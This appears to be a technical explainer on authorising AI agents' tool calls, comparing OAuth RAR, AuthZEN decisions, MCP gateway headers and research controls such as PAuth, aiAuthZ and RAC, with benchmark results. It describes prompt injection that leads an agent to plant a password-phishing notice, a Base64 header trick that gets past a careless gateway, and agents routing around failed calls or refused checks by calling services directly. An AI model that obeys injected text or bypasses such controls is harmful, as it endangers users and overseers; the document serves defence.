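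RAR also requires the authorization server to have information about the wiki. The server must reject unknown types and fields that don't belong to a type. To evaluate Ana's request properly, it would also need to check whether page 48213 exists and whether she may edit it. This is manageable if the wiki's operator also runs the authorization server. A general sign-in service for two hundred tool servers would need rules for each one's types, or would have to query the wiki, which would then make much of the decision.

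Clients have a similar problem, because the standard gives them no way to look up how to fill in a type's fields. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that servers publish this information and return a helpful error when a token's details are insufficient. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard.

The agent must also determine the exact action before it requests the token. It can't describe this edit until it has read the page, and another edit would need another token. Such a narrow token suits a single payment better than a long series of edits.

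### A decision when the call arrives

Writing Agent could instead keep its ordinary access token while the tool server consults a decision point about each call. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, define a common format for the question and the answer. The specification comes from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, and became final in January 2026. For the date correction, the tool server could send:

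```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "ana@example.com" },
  "action": {
    "name": "update_page",
    "properties": {
      "find": "Maintenance begins on 12 May.",
      "replace": "Maintenance begins on 19 May."
    }
  },
  "resource": { "type": "page", "id": "48213" },
  "context": {
    "client_id": "writing-agent",
    "agent_run": "writing-agent-run-52",
    "time": "2026-10-07T13:02:00Z"
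  }
}
```

The *subject* is the user or program that the decision is about. The *context* describes the circumstances, such as the time, and this wiki also uses it to identify the client and the running instance. The answer can be very short:

```json
{ "decision": true }
```

If the value is `false`, the tool server must block the call. The decision point can add a reason or request a stronger form of sign-in.

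The specification doesn't prescribe a policy language, so the wiki's operator can change the software behind the decision point without rewriting the tool server. It also leaves the contents of `context` mostly open, so a rule about `agent_run` works only if the enforcement point sends that value under that name.

With this design, the wiki's operator writes rules about the wiki's own pages, and no outside authorization server needs a definition of a page. But each call has to wait for a decision, and the operator must choose what happens when the decision point is down. Refusing every call is safer, but it would stop the nightly job.

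An enforcement point can send several authorisation requests in one message, but the decision point evaluates each one independently. To detect the combination of calls in the GitHub demonstration, the enforcement point would have to record the earlier call and include it in the context of the later one.

### One policy and three calls

The decision point could use a policy like this one, in an invented notation:

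```text
Refuse every call unless a rule allows it.

allow  when  subject is ana@example.com
       and   client_id is writing-agent
       and   action is get_page or update_page
       and   resource is page 48213

deny   when  action is set_public_link
       and   enabled is true

A deny rule overrides any allow rule.
```

No rule currently allows public links, but the deny rule protects against a later mistake, such as a new rule that lets Writing Agent do anything Ana can do on her team's pages.

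| Call on page 48213 | Arguments | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `update_page` | Replace "12 May" with "19 May" | Allow |
| `set_public_link` | `enabled` is true | Deny |
| `update_page` | Add "Confirm your password at wiki-login.example before maintenance begins" | Allow |

The policy handles the date correction and the public link as intended, but it also allows the agent to add the password notice, which could send Ana's colleagues to a site that steals their passwords. The agent may be following an instruction in a stranger's comment. The policy can't distinguish the notice from the date correction because both edits involve the same user, client, tool and page.

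A stricter rule could allow only new text of the form "Maintenance begins on [date]." That would block the password notice but not a wrong date. A rule that allowed only "19 May" would block both, but someone would have to type the correct date into the policy, which is as much work as correcting the page.

Surapani and colleagues suggest that the decision should also take into account whether the content that prompted a call had the authority to do so. In principle, the enforcement point could report in the context that the password notice came from a comment. This would be difficult for a tool server, because it has no access to how the model used the text that the model read.

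### A challenge that describes the transaction

*OAuth Transaction Challenge*, an individual proposal, not a standard, combines a check at the tool server with a narrow token. Suppose Writing Agent tries to turn on the notice's public link. The tool server refuses and returns a description of the transaction, including the page and the requested change. The client takes the description to the authorization server, which can apply its policy or ask Ana. If the authorization server approves, it issues a token for this transaction only, and the client repeats the call.

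The wiki writes the description, so the client doesn't have to work out which fields to send, as it would with RAR. The tool server can also issue the challenge when the agent already has the necessary scope. WorkOS gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a scope the user granted three hours earlier. A scope challenge doesn't apply there, but a transaction challenge could require a new decision about that deletion, though this would add an exchange with the authorization server.

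IETF's *STEPZ* (2025), a related Internet-Draft, also aims to make step-up authorisation work across different products. It is not a standard either.

### Where to put the enforcement point

Any of these checks works only if the call passes through the program that enforces it. There are four main places to put the enforcement point:

| Place | Information available there | Information usually missing | How an agent could avoid it |
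|---|---|---|---|
| Host application or MCP client | Ana's request, the conversation and the calls to every connected server | The page's current permissions | Run a script that calls the wiki |
| Gateway | The token, headers and arguments of each call sent through it | Ana's request and the page's contents | Connect directly to the tool server |
| Tool server | The arguments and the page they affect | Ana's request and calls to other servers | Call the wiki's API directly |
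| Underlying service | Current permissions and every operation on its data | The agent and the original tool call | Use a route around the service, such as a database password |

The agent at PocketOS called Railway's API directly, without instructions from an attacker. If a tool call fails and the agent can run commands, it may look for another way to finish the job.

An operator can make a gateway harder to bypass by configuring the tool server to accept connections only from the gateway. The gateway can also keep the credential for the wiki, so that the agent has no credential to use elsewhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys several systems that separate agents from credentials in this way. It also describes systems that intercept a browser's requests or confine the tool server's process, which can cover operations that a check on tool calls misses.

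Checks in the underlying service are the hardest to bypass, but that service may have the least information about who is acting. If the tool server calls the wiki's API under its own account, the request to edit page 48213 doesn't identify Ana or Writing Agent. Token exchange can preserve their identities if both servers support it. A company may therefore need to check calls in more than one place, for example in the host to compare them with Ana's request and in the wiki to apply her current permissions.

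### What the headers tell a gateway

The July 2026 headers already give a gateway the method and tool name. A tool's developer can also mark individual arguments for the client to copy into headers, so that the gateway doesn't have to parse the body to find them. If the wiki marks the page and the `enabled` setting, a request to publish the notice includes:

```http

Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: set_public_link
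Mcp-Param-Page: 48213
Mcp-Param-Enabled: true
```

This is enough for a gateway to apply the deny rule from the example policy. The text of an edit is less suitable for a header because it may exceed the size limit, which is only 4 to 8 kilobytes on some web servers, and because any program that handles the request could log it. The Model Context Protocol advises developers not to mark passwords, tokens or personal data for copying into headers.

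Permit.io's *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* recommends that gateways use the headers to sort calls by risk. A call to `read_ticket` might pass with few checks, while `drop_table` might need a person's approval. This works only if the tool names are informative. On Atlassian's server, an agent runs many tools through `executeWrite`, so the header would contain that name whether the agent was publishing a page or making a harmless change. The gateway would have to read the arguments to tell the difference.

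The gateway also can't assume that the headers are true, because the client writes them. A dishonest client could put `get_page` in the header and `set_public_link` in the body. Under the July revision, the tool server must reject the mismatch, but a server that uses an older version might not compare the two. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that gateways enforcing policy from the headers reject requests that declare an older version or none. A matching header shows only what the client requested, so the server must still check whether the user may access page 48213.

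Encoding creates another way around a careless gateway. MCP lets clients encode tool names in Base64 if they contain unusual characters, but a dishonest client could also encode an ordinary name:

```http
Mcp-Name: =?base64?c2V0X3B1YmxpY19saW5r?=
```

This decodes to `set_public_link`. The tool server decodes the header before comparing it with the body, so it would find no mismatch. A gateway that searched the undecoded header for forbidden names would let the call through. The specification requires gateways to decode names they need to inspect. A list of permitted tools is also safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the gateway then refuses any name it doesn't recognise.

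According to the Agentic AI Foundation, any policy engine can read these self-contained requests without shared memory. That is enough to enforce a rule about a single call, but limiting each session to one repository requires a record of earlier calls. The July revision also removed the protocol's session identifier, which a gateway could have used to group those calls. The gateway could group them by access token instead, but this would mix up two tasks that Ana runs at the same time.

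### When access changes after approval

Suppose that at 13:00 Ana approves a narrow, one-hour token for the date correction. Writing Agent is busy with another job. At 13:20, Ana moves to a different department and an administrator removes her access to the operations pages. At 13:40, the agent sends the edit.

If the tool server checks only the token's signature, expiry time and contents, it accepts the call. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a token's contents are fixed when it is issued, so they can't reflect later changes. The wiki may still refuse the edit if it checks Ana's current permissions. But if the tool server uses its own account, the wiki checks that account's permissions instead.

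If each call is authorised separately, the tool server checks Ana's access with the decision point at 13:40, and the decision point should refuse the call. It could still wrongly allow the call if it reuses a stored decision or hasn't yet received the update about her move. If the tool server relies on a narrow token instead, it can reduce the risk by checking with the authorization server, just before the edit, that the token is still valid. This is slower than checking the token locally, and it helps only if the authorization server has withdrawn the token because of the change in Ana's access.

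Even a fresh authorisation decision can become outdated while the action waits in a queue. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message whose recipient changes, or whose approval someone withdraws, before the system sends it. The system should check authorisation again immediately before sending the message, and treat any human approval as one input to that decision.

Retries cause a different problem, because an agent that sends an edit and receives no reply may be unable to determine whether the edit succeeded. Repeating a payment could charge someone twice, but repeating the date correction is fairly safe because the old sentence will be gone if the first attempt worked.

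### Permission for a call and permission for a task

A decision about one call doesn't establish which task the call serves. Suppose Ana asks the planning agent to move the maintenance window to 19 May. The agent has to edit the wiki, change a calendar entry and message the affected customers, using three tool servers with different operators. Each server makes its own decision and may prompt Ana separately. An auditor would later have to match the three logs by time and user. If the agent also messaged unaffected customers, the messaging server would have no record of Ana's instruction to check those calls against.

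Stricter rules at each server do not solve this. The messaging server could limit the agent to existing customers, but it would still lack information about which ones needed to hear about the maintenance. The effects of individually harmless calls can also add up. Surapani and colleagues identify limiting these combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

One response is to give the task its own identifier. In AAuth, a draft protocol separate from OAuth, the agent proposes a *mission*, and its text can't change once the user's own server approves it. With every call, the agent sends a reference to the mission that includes a SHA-256 hash of the text. All three servers could then record the same mission, so an auditor could find every related call. The hash identifies the approved text, but a person or program would still have to judge whether a particular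 message serves that mission.

Other systems derive permissions from the task. According to Zhou and Zhang's survey, Conseca derives a policy from context its operator has marked as trusted, so a stranger's comment should not affect the rules. MiniScope selects the permissions that the agent's proposed plan requires. For Ana's correction, such a system might produce the allow rule above without an administrator writing it.

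This is harder when the agent discovers part of the work during the task. It might find the old date on another page, and Ana would want that corrected too. A policy fixed at the start would block that edit. DRIFT, also in the survey, can revise its constraints partway through, but an attacker might then try to influence the revisions.

Ibrahim and Li propose attaching conditions to the delegation, such as an expiry after ten seconds or a requirement for secure hardware. The system would check these conditions, along with the agent's identity, at every action. An agent that delegates work to another agent would have to narrow the authority it passes on. One of their examples lets an agent edit proposals but not budgets. This scheme limits the agent more flexibly than a fixed token does, but it still describes the resources the agent may use, not the result the user wants.

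Within one company, a simpler arrangement might be enough. The host could attach a task number to each call, and every enforcement point could include that number in the AuthZEN context. This would connect the logs if the servers all used the same field and could rely on the host to fill it in correctly.

### Which credentials work with these designs

An agent can connect through OAuth or with an API token and still have each call checked, but only some credentials support a narrow RAR token:

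| Credential | Narrow token through RAR | AuthZEN decision on each call |
|---|---|---|
| Access token from a consent flow | Yes, with Ana's approval | Yes, with Ana as the subject |
| Access token from client credentials | Yes, if the authorization server's policy for the client allows it | Yes, with the job as the subject |
| Personal API token | Not directly | Yes, with Ana as the subject, but without the client's identity |
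| Service account key | Not directly | Yes, with the account as the subject |

An existing API token can't carry RAR details, because an authorization server has to issue the token that contains them. To combine the two methods, the agent can get a narrow OAuth token for a gateway, which checks the call and then makes it at the wiki with a stored API token. A transaction challenge could work the same way.

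Missing identities also affect which rules the decision point can apply. If Writing Agent connects with Ana's personal API token, the tool server has no verified client ID to send, so the example's allow rule never matches and the decision point refuses even the date correction. An administrator could remove the client condition, but the rule would then apply to every program that has Ana's token.

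With a service account key, the subject of the request changes:

```json
"subject": { "type": "service_account", "id": "wiki-jobs" }
```

The decision point can still restrict the agent to one page and forbid public links. It can't check whether Ana is allowed to edit the page or whether she lost her access at 13:20, because it can't distinguish her calls from her colleagues'. The host could add Ana's name to the context, but the decision point would have to trust the host, because the service account key doesn't prove that she made the request.

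## How well do per-call controls work in tests?

A control that checks each call can fail in two ways. In an *enforcement error*, the policy forbids a call but the system lets it through. In a *policy error*, the system applies the rule correctly but the rule is wrong, such as the rule that let Writing Agent add the password notice to Ana's page. Researchers can test for enforcement errors by attempting forbidden calls. Policy errors are harder to test for because someone has to decide independently what the user wanted.

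A system can also record a policy correctly but lose its details before enforcing it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that grants only a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks the credential properly but would let the agent send anything to anyone.

Four research systems from 2026 make their decisions while the agent is running. They differ mainly in where the rules come from.

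### A rule derived from the user's request

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system in which each server works out from the user's request which calls to expect. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to check the balance on a Citi credit card and, if it is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. No scope could contain the right payment amount, because that amount depends on a balance that only Citi can supply.

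The user signs the text of the request so that the agent can't alter it, and both banks receive a copy. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model has no access to web pages or other outside data, so an attacker can't plant instructions there for it to read. Ordinary software then extracts the part of the program that determines the call to this particular bank. In simplified notation, Chase's rule is:

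```text
balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi card)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from my Chase account, to my Citi card, balance / 4)
```

When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which also records the call that produced the figure. The agent's software attaches the envelope to the call to Chase. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and calculates that the payment should be $300. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent try two wrong payments first:

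| Payment the agent attempts | What Chase finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $301 to the Citi card | The amount should be $300 | Chase asks the user |
| A payment to John | The recipient should be the Citi card | Chase asks the user |
| $300 to the Citi card | The call matches the rule | Chase makes the payment |

PAuth never refuses a call outright. It asks the user a specific question, such as whether to transfer $301, and the user can still say yes.

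Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks. They took most from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks for studying prompt injection, and added five shopping tasks of their own. For each task, they replayed the correct calls and then issued wrong ones, which changed an amount or a payee, used a tool the task didn't need, or skipped a condition such as a spending limit. PAuth stopped all 634 wrong calls, whereas an ordinary OAuth scope would have let through every one that used a permitted tool.

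GPT-4.1 translated the tasks in the main runs, and three other models also produced correct programs for the tasks they were given. The results were the same when each group of tools ran as a separate MCP server. Translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and this cost recurs for every server. Every server also receives the user's whole request, even if it handles only a small part of the work.

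### When the generated rule is wrong

PAuth allowed the correct calls for all 100 tasks, but only after the researchers reworded some of them. With the original wording, 29 tasks led to a question for the user. One of these was to update a rent payment, but the request didn't give the new amount. In others, the agent had to follow details in a file or message, which the server can't predict from the request.

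Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up such details first, put them into the request, and ask the user to confirm the new text. This reduces later questions but gives an attacker another opening. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a report to the third address in a contacts file, and an attacker has changed that address. The agent copies the attacker's address into the request. If the user confirms it without noticing, the mail server will treat the attacker's address as the correct one.

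The server's model could also mistranslate a clear request. Sharma and colleagues argue that this would nearly always lead to an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule would permit an attacker's payment only if it happened to contain the attacker's account number. This is convincing for account numbers, but less so when the agent and the server misunderstand a request in the same way. If Ana asks to move the 12 May maintenance "forward a week", she might mean 5 May. If both models take it to mean 19 May, the wrong edit matches the wrong rule and goes through. The researchers treat ambiguous language as a separate problem and assume that requests are clear.

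Two of the researchers read the rules for all 100 tasks and found no errors, but one of the rules they print shows how difficult such a review can be. A user has moved house and gives the new landlord's account number for the rent. The rule looks for a standing order that already pays the new landlord. If the order still named the old landlord, the rule would find nothing, and the bank would question a correct change. The test data may contain a suitable order, since PAuth authorised every reworded task. Another rule permits a refund only with the subject line "Refund", which the user never specified, so an agent that wrote "Money back" would presumably trigger a question.

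### Rules tied to a verified user

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a system in which an administrator writes the policy and no model interprets the request. The policy lists which roles may use each tool and can restrict arguments such as file paths, web addresses and recipients. A gateway on a separate machine applies these rules, so an agent misled by an attacker can't read or change them.

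The user's software signs every message with that user's secret key. The gateway verifies the signature, and each tool call must then cite the latest verified message, which the gateway uses to determine whose permissions to apply. If a stranger in a shared chat writes that the owner has approved a deletion, the gateway ignores the claim and uses the stranger's own role. When the gateway refuses a call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives an error with the reason.

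Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios with dangerous tools available and ran each scenario five times. Anthropic's Fable 5 never attempted a dangerous call, while the most expensive model, Opus 4.8, did so at least once in four of the eight scenarios. Across all models, there was at least one attempt in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario (one model completed only four scenarios). The gateway stopped every attempt, but its policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and the test identified the caller as someone else. As Kodathala acknowledges, the perfect score therefore follows from the rule. It shows that the result doesn't depend on the model, but not that an administrator would write the right rule.

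One test used AgentDojo's banking tasks to evaluate a gateway that allowed payments only to known recipients. It used two models and 20 task-attack pairs in each condition. The gateway blocked all seven calls that the models made on the attacker's behalf. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which reduced task completion without an attack from 100% to 80% for both models. Since one payment accounts for the whole drop, there were apparently only five different tasks. No attack succeeded even without the gateway, so in this test it made the agents less useful without lowering the rate of successful attacks.

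The payment test also didn't depend on verified identity, because the attacker's instructions reached an agent working for the legitimate user. Identity mattered in a separate comparison on nine cases adapted from a study of real agents. The full system blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only arguments blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner and used a tool the owner was allowed to use. Kodathala wrote these simplified versions to represent rival designs and did not run the rivals' own software.

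Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, while a call to the model took more than a second. The decision time does not include the time a request needs to reach a gateway on another machine.

An agent can also bypass the gateway, much as the agent at PocketOS called Railway's API directly. When Kodathala tested two agent applications with their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

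### Checking a call against the steps before it

*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes RAC, a control built for sequences of calls that look harmless individually, as in the GitHub demonstration. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to find free meeting times in a calendar. The agent also has standing access to email and messaging, so it could search the employee's mail for background and then send a colleague a request to reschedule.

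RAC starts from a *grant*, which defines what the agent may do in this session. In this example, the agent may read one calendar to find free times but may not contact anyone. After each permitted step, RAC records what the agent did, where the data came from and what authority remains, then checks the next call against this record. The calendar search passes, but the email search fails because neither the grant nor the calendar result justifies reading email. RAC stops the call before it reaches the tool server, and no later step can use the refused call as justification.

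A list of permitted tools for the session would also have stopped the email search. RAC adds more protection when the tool is permitted but the purpose or the source of the data is wrong. In one of its tests, an agent is allowed to read a project file to summarise it, then tries to write the summary to an outgoing shared folder. The file system allows the write, but RAC refuses it.

Zhang and colleagues first tested RAC on 1,248 workflows, and it blocked all 1,008 that it was supposed to block. The best simpler control, which combined a list of tools with a record of the files and other resources used so far, missed 509 of them. But the researchers decided which workflows should be blocked using the same specification that RAC implements, so the result mainly shows that RAC follows its specification.

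A test with plans written by a language model is more informative, because the model had no information about RAC or the violations it checks for. The researchers generated 300 plans and kept 898 decisions whose correct answer was clear from the calls themselves. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden calls it encountered (92.8%), while the best simpler control blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). The totals differ because blocking one call can prevent an agent from reaching later ones. Most of RAC's misses involved plans that cited earlier notes whose origin the test data didn't fully record. Neither control refused a legitimate call in this test.

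Leaving out the unclear cases makes the scoring more reliable, but it also removes the cases in which a real policy is most likely to be wrong. RAC does not derive the grant from the user's words, so the test could not reveal mistakes in that step. If the grant allows the agent to read all the employee's email, RAC will keep that excessive permission.

The prototype also refuses any step that combines results from two earlier steps, such as a summary of two reports, even if the user has permitted the agent to read both. The researchers held all records in memory and found that 99% of checks took at most 0.377 milliseconds. Permanent storage or a remote policy service would make the checks slower.

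### Permission to use what the agent has obtained

An agent can also gain authority from what a permitted call returns. Suppose Ana's company lets an agent rent a cloud computer that can only read certain data, but the provider delivers one with administrator credentials. The order and payment are correct, but the agent can now do much more than the company intended.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, propose quarantining every new resource an agent acquires. A broker holds the credentials, queries the provider about what the resource can actually do, and compares the response with limits set in advance. These limits can cover everything the agent holds, so a policy might allow access to sensitive data or the ability to publish, but not both. The resource stays in quarantine if it exceeds the limits or if the provider's response is incomplete.

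The evidence is mathematical proofs and tests of a prototype. The proofs hold only if every relevant action passes through the broker and the provider's information is accurate. The prototype accepted all 20 legitimate scripted sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with real software containers on one machine, none of the 16 unsafe attempts started a container without permission. No language model chose the calls in either test. A complete sequence took a median of 2.0 milliseconds, without storage or network delays.

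Getting the necessary information may be the harder problem. Zhu and Wang examined 32 published data structures from five sources, including MCP and two commerce protocols. None supplied all 39 pieces of information their check requires.

### Comparing the results

| System | Source of the rules | Test | Forbidden calls stopped | Effect on legitimate work | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
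| PAuth | A language model at each server translates the user's request | 100 tasks and 634 scripted wrong calls | 634 of 634 | Questions on 29 tasks as first worded, none after rewording | $0.002 to $0.038 per task at each server |
| aiAuthZ | An administrator | AgentDojo banking, two models, 20 pairs in each condition | 7 of 7 | Task completion without an attack fell from 100% to 80% | Up to 0.03 ms per decision |
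| RAC | A separate system supplies the grant | 898 decisions from 300 plans written by a model | 207 of 223 | No legitimate call refused | Up to 0.377 ms for 99% of checks |
| Quarantine prototype | Limits set in advance | 60 scripted sequences | 40 of 40 unsafe sequences | All 20 legitimate sequences accepted | Median of 2.0 ms per sequence |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems. PAuth and aiAuthZ were both tested on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but one test used scripted wrong calls and the other depended on models falling for an attack. The forbidden calls in RAC's test violated a grant but weren't necessarily attacks. Each system's developers also built its test or adapted an existing one to the system.

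*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) points out that replaying recorded calls overstates security, because a live agent might find a way around a refusal. Replay also understates usefulness, because a live agent might finish the task by another permitted route. Both effects could apply to the scripted tests of PAuth and RAC.

### What other teams found

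Outside teams have tested some slightly older controls, including CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT. CaMeL keeps the agent's plan separate from the data it reads, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. Progent applies written rules to tools and their arguments. DRIFT can revise its constraints partway through a task. Most of the outside teams were promoting rival controls, so they had some interest in finding weaknesses.

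Two such teams report that no attack in AgentDojo succeeded against CaMeL (*ToolFence*, 2026; *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, 2026). Two of AgentDojo's creators also helped to build CaMeL. Both teams found that the agent completed only about 37% to 53% of its ordinary tasks with CaMeL, depending on the model. In one set of runs in *ToolFence*, the agent completed 66.3% of them without any defence and 43.1% with CaMeL.

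The protection was weaker on another benchmark, AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps. *ToolFence* reports that CaMeL reduced the share of successful attacks there from 76.3% to 35.2%. That is a large improvement, but a company that had seen only the AgentDojo result might have expected no attacks to succeed.

Task completion also depends heavily on the benchmark. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced tasks in which an agent must react to what it finds along the way. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* reports that agents with CaMeL completed none of these tasks. With DRIFT, completion fell from 52% on AgentDojo to 18% on AgentDyn for one model, and from 70% to 30% for another. Some of the drop may come from harder tasks, but a control that relies on a fixed plan is at a disadvantage when the plan must change. *AgentDyn* also reports that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation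 at steps such as requesting a one-time password by email, which lowered their scores.

Progent's test results depend on who wrote its policies. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested Progent with Progent's published policies for the AgentDojo agents, but had to write its own for the AgentDyn agents. For a third benchmark, it fitted the policies to examples of legitimate behaviour. If Progent blocks a useful call, the fault may therefore be in the policy rather than in the software that enforces it.

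When a language model judges each call, the results also depend on which model is used. In a test of the judge from *Agent-Sentry* on its own, replacing a larger model with a smaller one while keeping the same instructions raised the share of attacks blocked from 75.5% to 81.6%, but reduced task completion from 82.0% to 70.5%.

### Harmful calls that the policy permits

The tests give good evidence that software can block a call that a rule clearly forbids, provided the call goes through the check. The check usually takes well under a millisecond. The tests give much less evidence about harmful calls that the rules permit, because most of them score a system against its own rules or against attacks that those rules cover.

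*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) tests attacks in which the agent uses the tool that the task requires, but an attacker tries to supply one of the values, such as the recipient of a payment. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out a call containing the attacker's value. In two sets of runs, attacks succeeded in 39.58% and 37.50% of cases with DRIFT, and in 0.69% and 2.08% with CaMeL and its policies.

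CaMeL was safer than DRIFT, but without an attack, agents using it completed about half as many tasks (43.75% and 39.58%, compared with 86.11% and 79.86%). These figures don't show whether DRIFT's constraints were too loose or whether it failed to apply good ones.

A control that only selects tools can't detect a wrong value in a call, but it can still look effective on AgentDojo. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* examined one in which a language model chose the tools for each task in advance, and only 6.5% of attacks succeeded. This probably works because many of the attacks need a tool that the task doesn't.

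Tests can also miss excess permissions, because a system gets the same score with or without them if no attacker or model uses them. Zhou and Zhang therefore propose that benchmarks also measure which unauthorised actions remain possible, and record separately how often a control refuses a legitimate plan.

Of the four systems in the table, PAuth comes closest to stopping the password notice. If Ana's request specifies the exact change, from "12 May" to "19 May", the wiki can derive a rule that matches only that edit. An aiAuthZ policy that lets her edit the page would allow the notice, unless an administrator had also restricted the text. RAC would probably allow it too, because the page, the action and the stated purpose are all within the grant.

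PAuth loses this advantage if Ana asks for something less exact, such as a friendly paragraph about the maintenance. The wiki can't calculate in advance what such a paragraph will say, so PAuth would show her the agent's text for approval. If a stranger's comment has led the agent to include the password link, Ana has to notice it herself.

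## How much do human approvals limit an agent?

Ana's chance of noticing the password link depends on when she gives approval and what the screen shows. She may approve the agent once, when it connects, which covers a whole class of future actions, or she may approve each call as the agent proposes it, when she can check the details of that one action.

### What each screen would have to show

To judge the connection, Ana would need to know the most that the agent could do with its access. For Atlassian's Confluence write scope, a complete consent screen might read:

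```text
Writing Agent wants to act in Confluence as you.

Without asking you again, it could:
  - change any of the 3,000 pages that you can edit
  - make pages public, or change who can open them
  - use tools that Atlassian adds to this group later

This access continues while you are away, until it
expires or someone revokes it.
```

This would help her decide whether to trust Writing Agent with the wiki at all, but it couldn't help her judge a particular edit, because the agent hasn't proposed one yet.

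A prompt about one call can be much more specific. For the password notice, it might read:

```text
Writing Agent wants to change "Maintenance notice".

New text:       Confirm your password at wiki-login.example
                before maintenance begins
Who can read:   Everyone in the company
You asked for:  "Change 12 May to 19 May"
To undo:        Restore the previous version
```

The new text is plainly wrong when seen next to Ana's request. But few real prompts could show all of this, because the request is in the host application and the list of readers is in the wiki. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know not only whether an action was permitted, but also whether it matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

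### Where the prompt comes from

Most approval prompts come from the host, and the tool server can't detect whether anyone saw one. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year. Claude's chatbot, set to "Needs approval", once created an email draft without asking, and its message to the tool server marked approval as not required. ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission setting, but its agent mode could open Gmail in a remote browser that had no such settings. These products may have changed since.

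A tool server can also ask the user a question during a call, which MCP calls *elicitation*. In form mode, the client displays the question and returns the answer. In URL mode, it sends the user to a web page. The wiki could use either mode to ask Ana before it publishes a page and to tell her who could read it. With a form, the wiki still relies on the client, because a dishonest client could return "yes" without showing her anything. With a URL, the wiki can send Ana to its own web page and make her sign in before she answers. In both modes, the wiki must tie her answer to that exact call, or the agent could reuse her approval for another one.

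The third possibility is a separate approval service, which might send the request to Ana's phone or to her manager. Under a draft MCP proposal for such approvals, the tool server reports that the call is in progress while it waits for approval. The client checks back later, and the server applies its policy again before it runs the tool.

### What Atlassian's confirmation guarantees

Atlassian describes `executeRead`, `executeWrite` and `executeDestructive` as running other tools "with agent-level confirmation", but doesn't define the phrase or say which program must ask for confirmation. It probably means that the agent's application should check with the user. If so, the server would run a call even if the application never asked, and administrators couldn't rely on the confirmation to make the server block unapproved calls.

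The three names are still useful to a host that sets permissions by tool name. Ana could always allow `executeRead` and have the host ask before every `executeDestructive` call. `executeWrite` is more difficult because if she chooses "Always allow" when the agent stars a page, the host may not ask before the agent publishes one.

Neither the date correction nor the password notice would go through `executeWrite`, because agents call `updateConfluenceContent` directly.

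A few tools have their own safeguards. `updateJiraScreen` returns a plan and changes nothing until it receives an explicit commit, but the agent can send the commit itself. `getJiraWorkflowEditorLink` is stricter because it only returns a link to an editor with the proposed change filled in, and someone else has to apply it.

Agents can also give approvals. With the necessary write scopes, an agent using Ana's token can approve a pull request in Bitbucket or approve or decline a pending request in Jira Service Management. If her company relies on Ana's approval as a human check, it has to block her agent from using those tools.

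### Do people understand consent screens?

People seem to understand what an application can read much better than what it can change. In *Cognitive disconnect*, a working draft from about 2014, Robinson and Bonneau showed 600 online workers a permission message from Facebook's OAuth-based login system and asked them to choose from a list what the site could do. On average, the workers recognised a read permission 79.72% of the time and a write permission 25.91%.

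Facebook listed the read permissions separately but described eight write permissions with one phrase, such as "post to Facebook for you". Only 8.64% of respondents realised that an invented site called Hooli could add and modify photos. When the photo-sharing site Flickr requested the same permissions with the same message, 22% did. People apparently guessed the permissions from the site's purpose. Ana might similarly assume that a writing agent can only write, although its scope also covers public links.

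The survey is old, and its list of answers may have made people think harder than they would at a real login. Newer results are better, but they concern access to data. In *OAuthHub* (2026), between 91% and 97% of 100 participants understood that ordinary OAuth permissions would give three well-known apps full access to personal data. This agrees with the older result for reading, but the study didn't test whether people understand write access.

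People can also lose track of what they have approved. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (2021), 49% of participants with connected apps didn't know that at least one of those apps had access to their account data. 35% didn't know this about the app they had connected most recently, so the passage of time can't be the only reason.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

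Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex.

That may be true, but a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were acceptable. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 calls, of which 30 are bad:

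| | Careful user | User who refuses 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Bad calls refused | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
| Good calls refused | 0 of 970 | About 29 of 970 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

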